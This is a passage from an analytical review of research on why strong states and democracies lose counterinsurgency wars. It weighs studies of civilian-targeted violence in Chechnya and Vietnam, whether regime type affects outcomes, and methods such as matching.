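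Caverley tests this on Lyndon Johnson's administration. In a poll from June 1965, about 80% of Americans doubted or were unsure that air power alone could stop North Vietnamese infiltration of the South, but 58% wanted the bombing of the North to continue. Only 23% wanted to take the ground war into the North. Johnson shared the doubts about air power, telling a senator that March that "airplanes ain't worth a damn" while he was expanding the air campaign. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described the American way of fighting as "expensive in dollars, but cheap in life."

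An exchange in May 1965 illustrates both theories. McNamara advised Johnson to extend a pause in the bombing by three days to satisfy the editorial board of the *New York Times*, a clear example of Merom's educated critics. Johnson refused because he thought the public had never wanted the bombing to stop. Two years later Maxwell Taylor, one of his military advisers, warned that cutting back the bombing would rouse a large majority who believed in it and had so far kept quiet.

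This is good evidence about how Johnson's government chose to fight, but the evidence for the part of the theory about income is weaker. In a 1967 poll, among people who opposed a tax rise, the wealthier were less willing to accept one to pay for the war, as Caverley expects, but the differences were of borderline statistical significance. Caverley also has less to say about why the United States eventually left, since voters who find a war cheap have little reason to end it. Merom's critics may have mattered more after 1968, when support for the war broke down. Even then, Caverley notes, although most Americans thought going to war had been a mistake, a similar majority wanted to escalate and win.

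### Whether brutality has defeated insurgents

Merom's explanation of why democracies lose depends on brutality being effective, because otherwise refusing to use it would not put them at a disadvantage. He argues from history that brutality works and takes few resources. His examples include Cromwell's conquest of Ireland, in which about a third of the population died within ten years, and Saddam Hussein's massacres of the Kurds.

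For evidence on cost, Merom compares two colonial wars in Africa. Germany used 18,000 troops to put down risings in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1907, and committed genocide, killing tens of thousands of people. Britain used about 450,000 troops against the Boers between 1899 and 1902, spent ten times as much and lost 22,000 soldiers, most of them to disease. Schu finds this part of the argument convincing. But the Boers had modern rifles and artillery, and would have been expensive to fight whatever methods Britain used. Britain's methods were also brutal, and about 25,000 civilians died at its hands. The comparison cannot separate the effect of Germany's methods from the effect of its opponents' weakness.

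Norton (2005), in another review titled *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, objects more generally that Merom shows that great powers used brutal methods and won, but not that the methods caused the victories. As counterexamples, Norton cites victories in Greece in the 1940s, Malaya in the 1950s, and Central America in the 1980s and 1990s. These cases show that democracies and the governments they support can win. They are weaker evidence that anyone can win without brutality, since the British forcibly resettled about half a million people in Malaya, and the armies of El Salvador and Guatemala massacred villagers.

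Quiggin objects that in most of the historical cases resistance continued after the massacres and kept inflicting heavy losses on the conqueror, and that in none did the conqueror clearly gain more than it lost. Indonesia's occupation of East Timor, which Merom counts as a success, ended in 1999 after 24 years, when the Timorese voted for independence. Quiggin concludes that democracies are better at getting out of bad wars, which he considers a strength.

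He is partly answering a different question. A government can defeat an insurgency and still regret the conquest, and most of Ireland did not become independent until more than two and a half centuries after Cromwell. Still, it matters whether brutality ends resistance or only postpones it, and we can't tell which from Merom's list.

Comparing whole wars is a poor way to judge whether brutality works. States often turn to killing civilians when they are already losing, so brutality can look useless even where it helped. It can also look effective when a state massacres people in a war it would have won anyway. Some researchers have therefore compared villages within a single war.

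### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Armies usually shell places where insurgents are active, which makes it hard to tell whether the shelling caused later attacks or responded to earlier ones. Lyall therefore used fire from two Russian bases whose shelling had little to do with what the insurgents were doing. One base, which accounted for 71% of the strikes, followed a doctrine of firing at random times to hinder movement. At the other, most of the shelling was accidental or done by drunken soldiers.

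For each of 159 strikes, Lyall paired the village the Russians had shelled with one they had not. The villages in each pair were similar in population, poverty, terrain, recent insurgent attacks and recent Russian sweeps, among other things. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
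| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Comparison villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24% of the earlier level in the shelled villages. Across all the strikes, this is about 81 fewer attacks, with a margin of error from 28 to 136. Lyall also checked settlements within five kilometres and found no sign that the insurgents had moved their attacks there.

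Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented attacks that would have killed about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The shelling itself killed at least 265 people, so it was a success only by the standards of an army that gave very little weight to the villagers' lives.

Lyall suggests that the villagers blamed the insurgents for drawing the shelling and pressed them to stop attacking, or that the shelling showed that the insurgents could not protect anyone. The first explanation has a difficulty if the fire really was random, because restraining the insurgents would not have made the villagers safer. The villagers may have believed that it would, but Lyall's data cover only attacks, not beliefs.

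### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found the opposite. They used American military records on more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. They measured who controlled each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full Viet Cong control, based on American advisers' answers to detailed questions. Other records gave the location of almost every air strike, and they counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike landed within two kilometres of its centre.

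They then compared hamlets bombed in September with others that had the same rating in July. Among hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full control in December, against 51% of the others. Among those under moderate Viet Cong control in July, 39% of the bombed hamlets had moved towards the government, against half of the unbombed ones.

American pilots bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so the choice of targets could explain a link between bombing and Viet Cong control. Kocher and colleagues tried to account for this by matching hamlets on population, wealth, terrain, distance from a border and control of the surrounding district. After matching, bombing still made a hamlet under full Viet Cong control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way. They also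 used a separate method, predicting where bombs would fall in September from control in July and August, and again found that bombing helped the Viet Cong.

Neither method removes the worry completely. A five-point scale is crude, so two hamlets with the top rating might have differed a good deal in how firmly the Viet Cong held them. If pilots bombed the more firmly held one, it would probably have stayed under Viet Cong control even without the bombing. The shelling Lyall studied was nearly random, which makes it a cleaner test of cause and effect. But Kocher and colleagues compare far more places, and they find the same pattern among hamlets that leaned towards the government, where firm Viet Cong control before the bombing is a less likely explanation.

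### Why the findings conflict

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who co-wrote the Vietnam study, distinguishes selective violence, in which an army picks out individuals it suspects, from indiscriminate violence, in which it attacks people because of where they live or which group they belong to. To use invented figures, suppose an army kills 20% of the people who help the insurgents and 2% of those who don't. Staying out is much safer, so the violence deters people from helping. Now suppose it bombs whole villages and kills 10% of everyone. Staying out no longer protects anybody, and joining may even be safer if the insurgents have tunnels and warnings of attack. Selective violence is hard to carry out because insurgents look like civilians, and if an army picks the wrong people often enough, staying out is no safer than helping.

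This can explain why some brutal campaigns succeed and others fail, but not why the Chechnya and Vietnam studies differ, since both dealt with indiscriminate violence. The time span cannot explain the difference either, because it was about three months in both.

The findings may differ partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues looked at who controlled each hamlet. Attacks can become rare because insurgents have been beaten or because they control an area so firmly that they have nobody nearby to attack. The second possibility seems unlikely for Chechnya as a whole, where the number of active fighters fell from at least 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 in 2005. It is harder to rule out for a single village over 90 days.

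Kocher and colleagues also point to how the insurgents were organised. Chechen groups had 10 to 25 fighters each and were mostly based in particular villages, so their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, and angry villagers could do little to change its plans. This explanation is plausible, but two wars are too few to confirm it. If it is right, the same bombardment can weaken one insurgency and strengthen another.

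Neither study can show how the violence affected the war as a whole. Lyall's method subtracts the change in comparison villages from the change in shelled ones. If news of the shelling made people all over Chechnya more willing to fight, attacks would rise in both groups and the subtraction would remove the effect. In Vietnam, American bombing of one hamlet could likewise affect people in an unbombed hamlet who had relatives there, and a comparison of the two would miss that effect. Lyall warns against inferring who wins a war from changes over 90 days.

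The effect of brutality may also depend on when it is used. Alex Weisiger's *Victory without peace* uses statistical tests and paired cases to study countries that have just lost a conventional war to an invader. It argues that the conqueror cannot expect to win over the defeated population, but that a quick and often brutal response to the first resistance can stop others from joining. Deterring an insurgency that has not yet formed is a different task from defeating one that already has an organisation, recruits and dead to avenge. So Merom may be right that some conquerors succeeded through terror, and still be wrong that more of it would have won the war for France in Algeria or the United States in Vietnam.

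### Whether democracies really hold back

Merom also assumes that democracies are less brutal than other states. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, compared how many civilians different regimes killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other regimes to kill more than 50,000. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, and perhaps more. They did not become more restrained in recent wars.

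These were wars between states, often with far more at stake than a colonial insurgency, and Merom could reply that he never denied that democracies are ruthless when they feel threatened. The findings even fit his view that leaders who fear losses among their own troops turn to methods that kill civilians. But they count against the idea that democratic values reliably prevent such methods. So does Vietnam, where the stakes for the United States were limited. Kocher and colleagues cite Guenter Lewy's estimate that military operations killed 300,000 South Vietnamese civilians between 1965 and 1974. Protests at home may have limited the killing, but a great deal still took place, and the United States lost anyway.

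### Why studies of democracies are not enough

The belief that democracies are too soft for these wars is older than Merom's book. *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency* (Engelhardt 1992) quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who said in 1981 that Khrushchev had been right to call democracies soft and unable to fight wars of national liberation. Many analysts agreed, usually citing Vietnam and Lebanon.

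Merom's main cases are also democracies that failed. Although they can show that protest came before a withdrawal, and sometimes that leaders acted because of it, they cannot show that a dictatorship in the same position would have stayed and won. Caverley's detailed evidence has the same limit because it comes from one democracy in one war.

To test whether democracy makes a country more likely to lose to insurgents, researchers have to compare democracies with autocracies that fought similar insurgents with similar armies, and count defeats by the same rules for both. Suppose that democracies lose 60% of these wars. Democracy looks like a serious handicap if autocracies lose 30%, but not if they also lose 60%, even if the French or American records clearly show that leaders worried about public opinion.

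## The view that regime type makes no difference

Engelhardt made such a comparison in 1992, using the ten countries that had fought the most and the largest counterinsurgency wars since 1945. Five were democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) and five were not (the Soviet Union, China, Portugal before its 1974 coup, Cuba and South Africa). He left out ongoing wars and counted a war as a success if the country achieved the goals it had started with. By this rule Britain succeeded in Kenya as well as Malaya, because in his reading it was fighting for independence under friendly governments, not permanent rule.

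| | Wars | Successes | Partial successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 16 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 37.5% |
| Authoritarian governments | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 33% |

Both groups failed more often than they succeeded, and the democracies did no worse. There are too few cases to support a stronger conclusion. If the Soviet Union had succeeded in Afghanistan, the authoritarian success rate would have been 44%, higher than the democracies'. The margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 39 percentage points in either direction, so these results are consistent with democracy being either a severe handicap or a great advantage.

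The democracies' win rate also depends heavily on Britain, which won four of its seven wars, while the other democracies won two of their nine. Engelhardt partly credits British restraint, such as the refusal to shell or bomb inhabited villages in Malaya, though he acknowledges cases of torture and abuse in Kenya and Palestine. But Britain also had some easier opponents. The Malayan insurgents came mostly from a minority, and no outside regular army came to help them. Where the British faced a nationalist movement with broad support, as in Palestine and Cyprus, they failed or only partly succeeded. Engelhardt concludes that foreign help for the insurgents and the breadth of their cause mattered much more than the counterinsurgent's form of government.

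He did find a difference in how many deaths governments would accept. By his figures, an average of 639 soldiers died in each war that democracies won or partly won, and 14,508 in each war they lost. He seems to have divided each total by one war too few, since the numbers in his table give averages of about 547 and 12,700. A bigger problem is that Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam account for almost 98% of the deaths in the lost wars. The other five defeats with known losses averaged about 490 deaths, slightly fewer than the successes, so democracies also lost wars in which relatively few soldiers died.

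Authoritarian governments, by contrast, sometimes won despite heavy casualties. Engelhardt gives low estimates of 20,000 Soviet dead in the Baltic states and 40,000 Chinese dead in Tibet, although these come from books published in the 1980s, before the Soviet archives opened. Relative to population, Portugal's dictatorship lost about five times as many soldiers as the United States did in Vietnam, and the fighting ended only after a coup overthrew the regime. These cases fit Merom's claim that democracies are less willing to sacrifice their soldiers, but not his conclusion that they therefore lose more often.

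The three authoritarian successes, in the Baltic states, western Ukraine and Tibet, were all in places the government had annexed and meant to keep. Most of the democracies' wars were in colonies or foreign countries that they could leave. A difference like this can make regime type appear to affect outcomes when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

### How the kind of war can distort the comparison

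Suppose that occupiers win 30% of their wars and governments fighting at home win 60%, whatever their regime type. Suppose also that 80% of democracies' wars are occupations, compared with 20% of autocracies' wars.

| | Occupations won | Home wars won | Total won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wars fought by democracies | 24 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 36 |
| 100 wars fought by autocracies | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 54 |

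In this example, autocracies win 54% of their wars and democracies win 36%, although regime type has no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when something that affects the outcome, here occupation, is also more common under one kind of regime.

Confounding can also hide a real handicap. In a changed version of the example, democracies are worse than autocracies at both kinds of war, winning 20% of occupations and 50% of home wars. But they fight 80% of their wars at home, while autocracies fight 80% of theirs abroad, so democracies win 44% overall and autocracies 36%. Neither a near-tie like Engelhardt's nor a wide gap therefore shows whether regime type matters.

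Wealth probably confounds the link between democracy and defeat. Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, points out that richer countries tend to be more democratic and to have more mechanized armies, and other researchers have linked mechanization to defeat. If mechanization is the cause, a rich autocracy with the same army would lose too.

Scholars of wars between states have had the same argument, although democracies seem to do unusually well in those wars. They were on the winning side in 23 of the 28 interstate wars since 1815 that involved a democracy and did not end in a draw. In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) doubts that democracy was the reason. Some of these democracies were far stronger than their opponents, and others had autocratic allies that supplied most of the strength. In some wars, one side also had much more at stake than the other, so it is impossible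 to tell whether its regime or its interests decided the result. Desch concludes that regime type hardly matters in these wars either.

### Matching and Lyall's test

Matching is one way to reduce confounding. For each war that a democracy fought, a researcher looks for one that an autocracy fought in similar circumstances and compares the outcomes. In the first example above, the researcher would compare occupations with occupations and home wars with home wars. Democracies and autocracies would each win 30% of their occupations and 60% of their home wars, so the false gap would disappear.

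Real cases differ in many ways at once, so exact matches are rare. Researchers often use a model to estimate how likely a country with a given income, population and so on is to be a democracy. They then pair democracies with autocracies that have about the same estimated probability, and discard cases without a close counterpart. Next, they check whether the two groups are now alike on average, and they may run an ordinary regression on the matched cases to adjust for any remaining differences.

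A regression on all the cases can adjust for income too, but it becomes unreliable if nearly all the democracies are rich and nearly all the autocracies poor. It then extrapolates from the records of poor autocracies to estimate how a rich one would have done. Matching avoids this by leaving out countries that have no similar country of the other regime type to compare them with. But it can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as the skill of the insurgents' leaders.

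Jason Lyall, who used matching to compare Chechen villages, applied the method to whole wars in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010). He studied insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and included both autocracies and democracies, so he could test whether otherwise similar governments of different types had different results. He found no relationship between democracy and defeat. Getmansky describes his article as the only earlier study of democracy and civil war to deal properly with confounding. Lyall also found no relationship between democracy and how long the wars lasted, and Horowitz, in *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, lists several other studies of civil war with the same result.

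This is a serious problem for Merom. If democratic politics generally made defeat much more likely, democracies should have lost more often in Lyall's comparison. Merom's account of France may still be right, since voters and critics can push a democracy out of a war that an autocracy would also have lost for some other reason.

### Governments that never have to fight

Studying only wars that took place can also mislead researchers because of a selection effect. Getmansky compares the problem to a trial that gives vitamin C to patients already in hospital with flu. Even if they die as often as patients given a placebo, the vitamin might still keep people from catching flu or from becoming ill enough to need a hospital.

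Democracy could work in a similar way. If it made governments better at fighting insurgents, potential rebels would have a reason not to challenge them, and if it made governments worse at it, those governments would have a reason to offer concessions before a war began. Either way, many of the wars in which regime type would have mattered most would never happen, and the rest would show little difference between democracies and autocracies.

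To test this, Getmansky needed data on countries at peace as well as at war, so she followed countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007. She included conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, and counted a government as winning only if the insurgents ceased to exist. That happened in 40% of the conflicts that ended. Insurgents won 18%, and the rest ended in concessions or a temporary lull.

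Getmansky measured regime type in three ways. The first was a general test of democracy, a Polity score of at least +7. The second was the size of the winning coalition, the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A leader who depends on a few generals can pay them off, but one who depends on millions of voters will find it cheaper to provide public goods such as roads and security. Getmansky expected public goods to make rebellion less attractive and to help the government win any war that broke out. The third was executive constraint, or how far legislatures and courts limit what a leader can do. This measure is the closest of the three to what Merom blames for democracies' defeats. If he is right, constrained leaders should avoid these wars where they can and lose more of the ones they fight.

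She matched countries on income, urbanisation, oil exports, ethnic and religious divisions, foreign support for the government, recent independence, British colonial rule and the share of Muslims in the population.

| Feature of the regime | Chance that an insurgency starts | Chance that the government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Polity score of +7 or more | Lower after matching, but only borderline reliable | Lower before matching, no reliable effect after |
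| Broad winning coalition | About half | No reliable effect |
| Strong executive constraints | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

The clearest result is that governments with broad coalitions were about half as likely as those with narrow ones to face a new insurgency in any given year (risk ratio 0.51, confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). The difference of 1.7 percentage points implies yearly risks of roughly 3.5% for narrow coalitions and 1.8% for broad ones. At those rates, about half of the countries with narrow coalitions would face at least one insurgency over twenty years, compared with three in ten of those with broad coalitions. In Turkey, one of the study's examples, a coup in 1980 narrowed the government's coalition, and a Kurdish insurgency began four years later.

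Getmansky suggests that democracies may be better counterinsurgents, and that nobody sees this because the governments that would do best seldom have to fight. That is possible, but governments with broad coalitions may face fewer rebellions simply because their people have fewer grievances. In that case, the lack of rebellions wouldn't be evidence of how well these governments would fight.

Her results on income also count against her selection argument. If governments and rebels foresaw the effect of regime type so well that it no longer showed in the outcomes, they should have foreseen the effect of wealth too, since wealth is just as easy to observe. Yet in her tests of coalitions and of executive constraints, richer governments were significantly more likely to win. Both sides seem to anticipate outcomes only partly, so regime type could still have some effect once a war has begun.

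### How large an effect the data could still hide

Before matching, democracies in Getmansky's data were significantly less likely to win. After matching, the link was no longer statistically reliable. Confounding may have produced the original link, but matching also cut the sample from 1,151 country-years of insurgency to 403, and smaller samples give less precise estimates.

The published coefficients are −0.031 before matching and −0.411 after, but they are probably on different scales, because Getmansky describes the earlier result in terms of higher Polity scores. If −0.031 is the effect of one point on the 21-point scale, a move from −7 to +7 would have an effect of −0.43, almost the same as the estimate after matching. In that case, matching left the estimated handicap about the same size but made the estimate less certain.

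These coefficients are easier to interpret as probabilities. If an autocracy has a 10% chance of defeating its insurgents in a given year, the estimate after matching implies a 4.5% chance for a similar democracy, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 11.7%. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a democratic handicap large enough to vindicate Merom. Even this margin may be too narrow, because several years of the same war are not independent observations.

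The estimate for executive constraints is even less precise. For the same autocracy, the chance of winning with strong constraints could be anywhere from 2.5% to 19%. Getmansky takes her results as evidence that legislatures and courts do not make democracies worse at counterinsurgency, but the results are inconclusive.

A null result is strong evidence against an effect only if the margin of error excludes any effect big enough to matter, and that requires data on a great many wars. Suppose autocracies really win 60% of their wars and democracies 50%. In a comparison of 100 wars of each, the usual statistical test would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

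Misclassifying regimes also tends to pull estimates of regime type's effect towards zero. Horowitz points out that most studies of how long civil wars last record a country's regime in the year before the war begins and keep that label until the war ends. Burma's war against the Karen, an ethnic minority, began under a democracy in 1949 and lasted until 2012. Burma was authoritarian for most of that time, but such a study would count all 63 years as a democracy's war. When Horowitz followed each war only until the regime changed, the estimated effects of regime type became much stronger.

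### The powers that drop out

Getmansky left out foreign interventions, such as the American war in Vietnam, because states become involved in foreign wars and domestic rebellions in different ways. Her matched sample, which compares democracies with similar autocracies, also excludes the United States as a domestic case, because no autocracy is close enough to it in income, urbanisation and education. It excludes most years for the Soviet Union and China for lack of similar democracies. Excluding these cases was better than comparing dissimilar countries, but the remaining cases have little to do with the great powers whose defeats started the argument.

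Dropping countries can also affect the result for those that remain. Getmansky notes that the autocracies she dropped had experienced few insurgencies. Without them, autocracies looked more prone to insurgency, which contributed to her finding that democracies face fewer insurgencies when she defines democracy by Polity score.

Her data seem to include some colonial wars, and one of her examples shows how misleading they can be. Portugal in 1964 and Romania in 1992 were similar in income, oil and girls' schooling, but Portugal had a narrower coalition. Portugal faced a new insurgency in 1964, while Romania stayed peaceful in 1992. But the war that began in Mozambique in 1964 was against Portuguese rule, and Romania had no colonies, so Portugal's empire is a more obvious explanation than the size of its coalition.

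Her argument about public goods does not carry over to occupiers. An occupier's government does not need the occupied people's support to stay in office, so it may provide excellent public goods at home and almost none to them. Wells's *Why Democratic Occupiers Struggle* partly fills this gap with a study of 70 wars of occupation between 1800 and 2005. Democracies and autocracies won about equally often, though democracies gave up at lower casualty levels.

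### Findings of a difference

Zhukov (2007), in *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000*, compared 191 insurgencies, including colonial and other foreign wars, and found that whether regime type matters depends on the definition of success. His lenient definition requires only that the government disrupt the insurgents' ability to keep fighting. His strict definition also requires at least five years of relative peace, with the government in control of the territory.

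| Regime | Wars | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 67 | 78% | 25% |
| Mixed regimes | 56 | 52% | 9% |
| Autocracies | 68 | 38% | 15% |

Democracies were still more likely to succeed under the lenient definition after Zhukov adjusted for terrain, the insurgents' aims, the historical period and the state's resources. Their odds of success were about four times those of autocracies. If an autocracy had a 38% chance of success, a comparable democracy would have a chance of about 71%. Under the strict definition, the advantage disappeared after the same adjustments, and military spending and industrial output were better predictors. Only 32 wars met the strict standard, so the analysis could again have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

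Zhukov's results are too uncertain to show that democracies are four times as good at suppressing insurgents. He calls them preliminary, and he had to judge many outcomes from histories of individual wars. He also took each state's Polity score from the last year of the war, when the war may already have changed the regime. Portugal's wars, for example, helped to bring down its dictatorship, and using the final year's score could attribute the outcome to the wrong government. Still, his figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that democracies are especially bad at these wars.

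The democracies' advantage vanished when they fought on behalf of an autocratic government, as the United States did in South Vietnam. Even by a lenient definition, such partnerships succeeded only four times, in Iraqi Kurdistan (twice), Saudi Arabia and Oman, and each time the foreign power was Britain. Multiplying Zhukov's estimates together gives a democracy in such a partnership less than a third of the odds of success of an autocracy fighting without one. He argues that the client government escapes the limits and criticism that otherwise help a democracy correct its mistakes. In Haiti, for example, the governments that the United States supported after 1915 dissolved the legislature, and forced labour was imposed on the population. The estimate rests on few cases, but it could explain some of democracies' poor reputation, because Vietnam contributed so much to that reputation.

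After the same adjustments, states that sent forces to a foreign country or colony had about a quarter of other states' odds of lenient success and less than a tenth of their odds of strict success. Distance alone made no reliable difference, so the length of supply lines does not seem to be the main reason occupation is difficult. Britain won the Third Maori War almost 19,000 kilometres from home, while Vietnam failed against the Khmer Rouge in neighbouring Cambodia.

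*Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency* (Asal, Deloughery and Sin, 2016) reports the finding most favourable to Merom. It separates political competition from political inclusion. South Africa under apartheid, for example, had competitive elections for white voters but denied the black majority the vote. Neither feature by itself affected success against insurgents, but countries with both lost significantly more often. Asal and colleagues think such countries are less willing to be as ruthless as victory requires.

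This does not have to contradict Lyall. Suppose inclusive democracies win 30% of their wars, other democracies win 60%, and each group fights half of the democracies' wars. Democracies as a whole then win 45%. If autocracies also win 45%, a researcher who groups all democracies together will find no effect of regime type.

The proposed explanation is weaker than the statistical finding. It assumes that more repression would have won these wars, but the evidence from Chechnya and Vietnam doesn't settle whether it would have. Inclusive democracies are also mostly recent, and strong powers of all kinds have done worse against insurgents since 1945, so the historical period could explain the link instead. Several researchers have found no effect for democracy as a whole, and trying combinations of its features after that makes an accidental link more likely, so the result needs a test on wars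 that were not in the original data.

### Effects that may cancel out

Freedom from restraint may help autocracies in some ways and harm them in others. *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Zhukov 2007), a separate study of the Soviet campaign in western Ukraine, found that authoritarian governments have advantages in planning and carrying out these campaigns, but that the excesses these governments permit can easily reverse those advantages. If the gains and losses are about equal across many wars, autocracies will win as often as democracies, though regime type would still affect how each wins or loses.

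The findings on duration may hide something similar. Horowitz studied 51 civil wars between 1944 and 2019 in which an ethnic group was fighting over part of a state's territory. At any given time, an authoritarian government's war was 6.8 times as likely to end as a democracy's. Horowitz's main explanation is that voters would punish elected leaders for giving away part of the homeland, while autocrats are freer to make a deal. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In the main analysis, authoritarian governments were more likely than democracies to end their wars by agreement, but the result was only borderline statistically significant and appeared only after adjusting for what each side demanded.

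Nakao (2026), in *Democratic victory and war duration*, uses formal models to ask why democracies seem less likely to win wars of any kind the longer they last. Elected leaders may be slow to admit defeat because citizens would punish them for breaking a promise too soon, or democratic armies may become less effective over time. Both models predict similar choices of military strategy, so evidence on strategy cannot show which is right. The pattern could also be a selection effect, because if democracies win their easier wars quickly, most of their long wars will be ones they were always likely to lose.

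Voters have less reason to insist on keeping a distant country than part of their own. In Zhukov's data, which include foreign wars, democracies' wars were about three years shorter than autocracies' after adjustment, though this result was only borderline reliable. Democracies may therefore fight longer than autocracies at home but leave sooner as occupiers. If so, a study that pools both kinds of war could find no average effect on duration, as Lyall did, because the two effects would offset each other.

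## Explanations from strategy, war aims, machines and foreign occupation

Regime type seems to make little difference to who wins these wars. Strong powers already had less at stake than their opponents in the nineteenth century, when they usually won. So neither regime type nor unequal stakes explains why their win rate fell. Several researchers have looked for the cause in how the two sides fight, what the strong power wants, which machines its army uses, and whether it is fighting in someone else's country.

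### Opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft classifies strategies by what they are meant to destroy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight, as when an army marches on a capital and the defenders try to stop it. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight. For the weak side this means guerrilla war, in which the stronger army loses soldiers, supplies and, above all, time. For the strong side it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by harming civilians.

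He argues that the strong side wins when both sides use the same approach, because nothing reduces its advantage in power. When the approaches differ, the weak side can avoid or deflect that power, and the war lasts longer. The American war in Vietnam included all four combinations, and he says each turned out as the theory predicts.

| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Example from Vietnam |
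|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong | American battles against regular North Vietnamese units |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla war | Weak | American search-and-destroy missions against the Viet Cong |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak | The bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla war | Strong | The Phoenix programme, which targeted Viet Cong leaders |

Arreguín-Toft found that in wars between 1800 and 1998, the strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average compared with 2.69, as we would expect if delay defeats the strong side. Foreign help does not explain the pattern, because weak sides that received none were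 still three times as likely to win an opposite-approach war as a same-approach one.

However, only about 22 of the wars were opposite-approach, so the true figure behind the 63% could be from about 43% to 83%. Some of the individual results are also hard to accept. Arreguín-Toft records the Cuban war of 1895–98 as a win for the strong side, although Spain lost the island in 1898 after the United States intervened, and the Yakima War of 1855–58 as a defeat for the United States, even though it forced the Yakama people onto a reservation.

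His classification of strategies is a bigger problem, because it sometimes depends on how the war went. One of his tests for barbarism is whether a state kept bombing and accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. A successful bombing campaign is unlikely to meet that test. Strategies changed during 29 of the wars, and he classified each of those wars by its last combination of strategies. He counts the Boer War as a same-approach victory because Britain was using concentration camps against a guerrilla enemy by the end. Armies tend to abandon failing strategies, so the last one is more likely to be the one that worked.

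He replies that this simplification makes his test harder, since it hides failures that the strong side recovered from. When he scored each combination of strategies separately, the pattern was stronger, with weak sides winning 78% of the opposite-approach contests and 23% of the others. This answers the complaint about using the last strategy, but not the complaint about his definition of barbarism.

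The theory is also meant to explain why strong powers began to lose. After the Second World War the great powers built mechanized armies to fight each other in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Vietnam, Cuba and elsewhere copied the guerrilla war that Mao Zedong had fought in China. Opposite approaches should therefore have met more often, and the share of asymmetric wars in which they did rose from 5.9% in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998.

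But this rise is too small to explain much of the decline. If the strong side had always won 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of opposite-approach ones, its overall win rate would have fallen from about 74% to 67%. It actually fell from 88% to 49%, so the changing mix of strategies accounts for perhaps a sixth of the decline. Some of the other defeats, such as Russia's by Japan in 1904–05, did not involve guerrillas.

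### What this means for Mack's theory

Arreguín-Toft accepts Mack's view that pressure at home drove the United States out of Vietnam, but he rejects the idea that a state cares less about a war because it is much stronger than its opponent. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it thought its empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and that route on control of southern Africa. American leaders similarly came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. He argues that they limited the war because they feared Chinese intervention, not because they thought the stakes were low.

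He also doubts that North Vietnam's resolve came from being the weaker side. He attributes it to nationalism and to anger at the bombing, which led even people who disliked communist rule to fight the foreign attacker. If so, the strong power's own attacks helped create its opponent's resolve.

These are fair objections to inferring each side's stakes from its relative power, but much of Mack's theory holds despite them. Arreguín-Toft himself thinks strong powers are politically vulnerable, but only when victory takes longer than expected. The greater a state's advantage, the faster its public expects it to win, and the worse its leaders look when it doesn't. This adds public expectations to Mack's theory, so a five-year war could be tolerable to a public that had expected ten years but intolerable to one that had expected six months.

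It also explains why an effective method may still take too long. In the north of South Vietnam, small groups of US Marines lived alongside village militias and protected the villages from the Viet Cong. Arreguín-Toft considers this method effective, but it could only work slowly, and American leaders had promised a quick victory.

His view of barbarism is less consistent. He thinks it can defeat guerrillas militarily but "invariably backfires" if the aim is long-term political control. Most occupiers want political control, so it is odd that he treats barbarism against guerrillas as a winning combination. His example of success is Russia's conquest of the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859. The Russians cut down much of Chechnya's forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. He counts deforestation as a violation of the laws of war, but the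 treaties he relies on date from 1899 and later. Deforestation worked by removing the insurgents' hiding places, so the case offers little evidence about whether terror breaks a population's will.

### Aims that depend on the other side's compliance

The strong power's aims may matter more than the strategies used. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan argued in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) that strong states usually achieve aims they can secure by force alone, but often fail when they need the other side to comply. An army can seize a province or overthrow a government without its opponents' agreement, but people can refuse to obey a new government for as long as they are willing to suffer for it.

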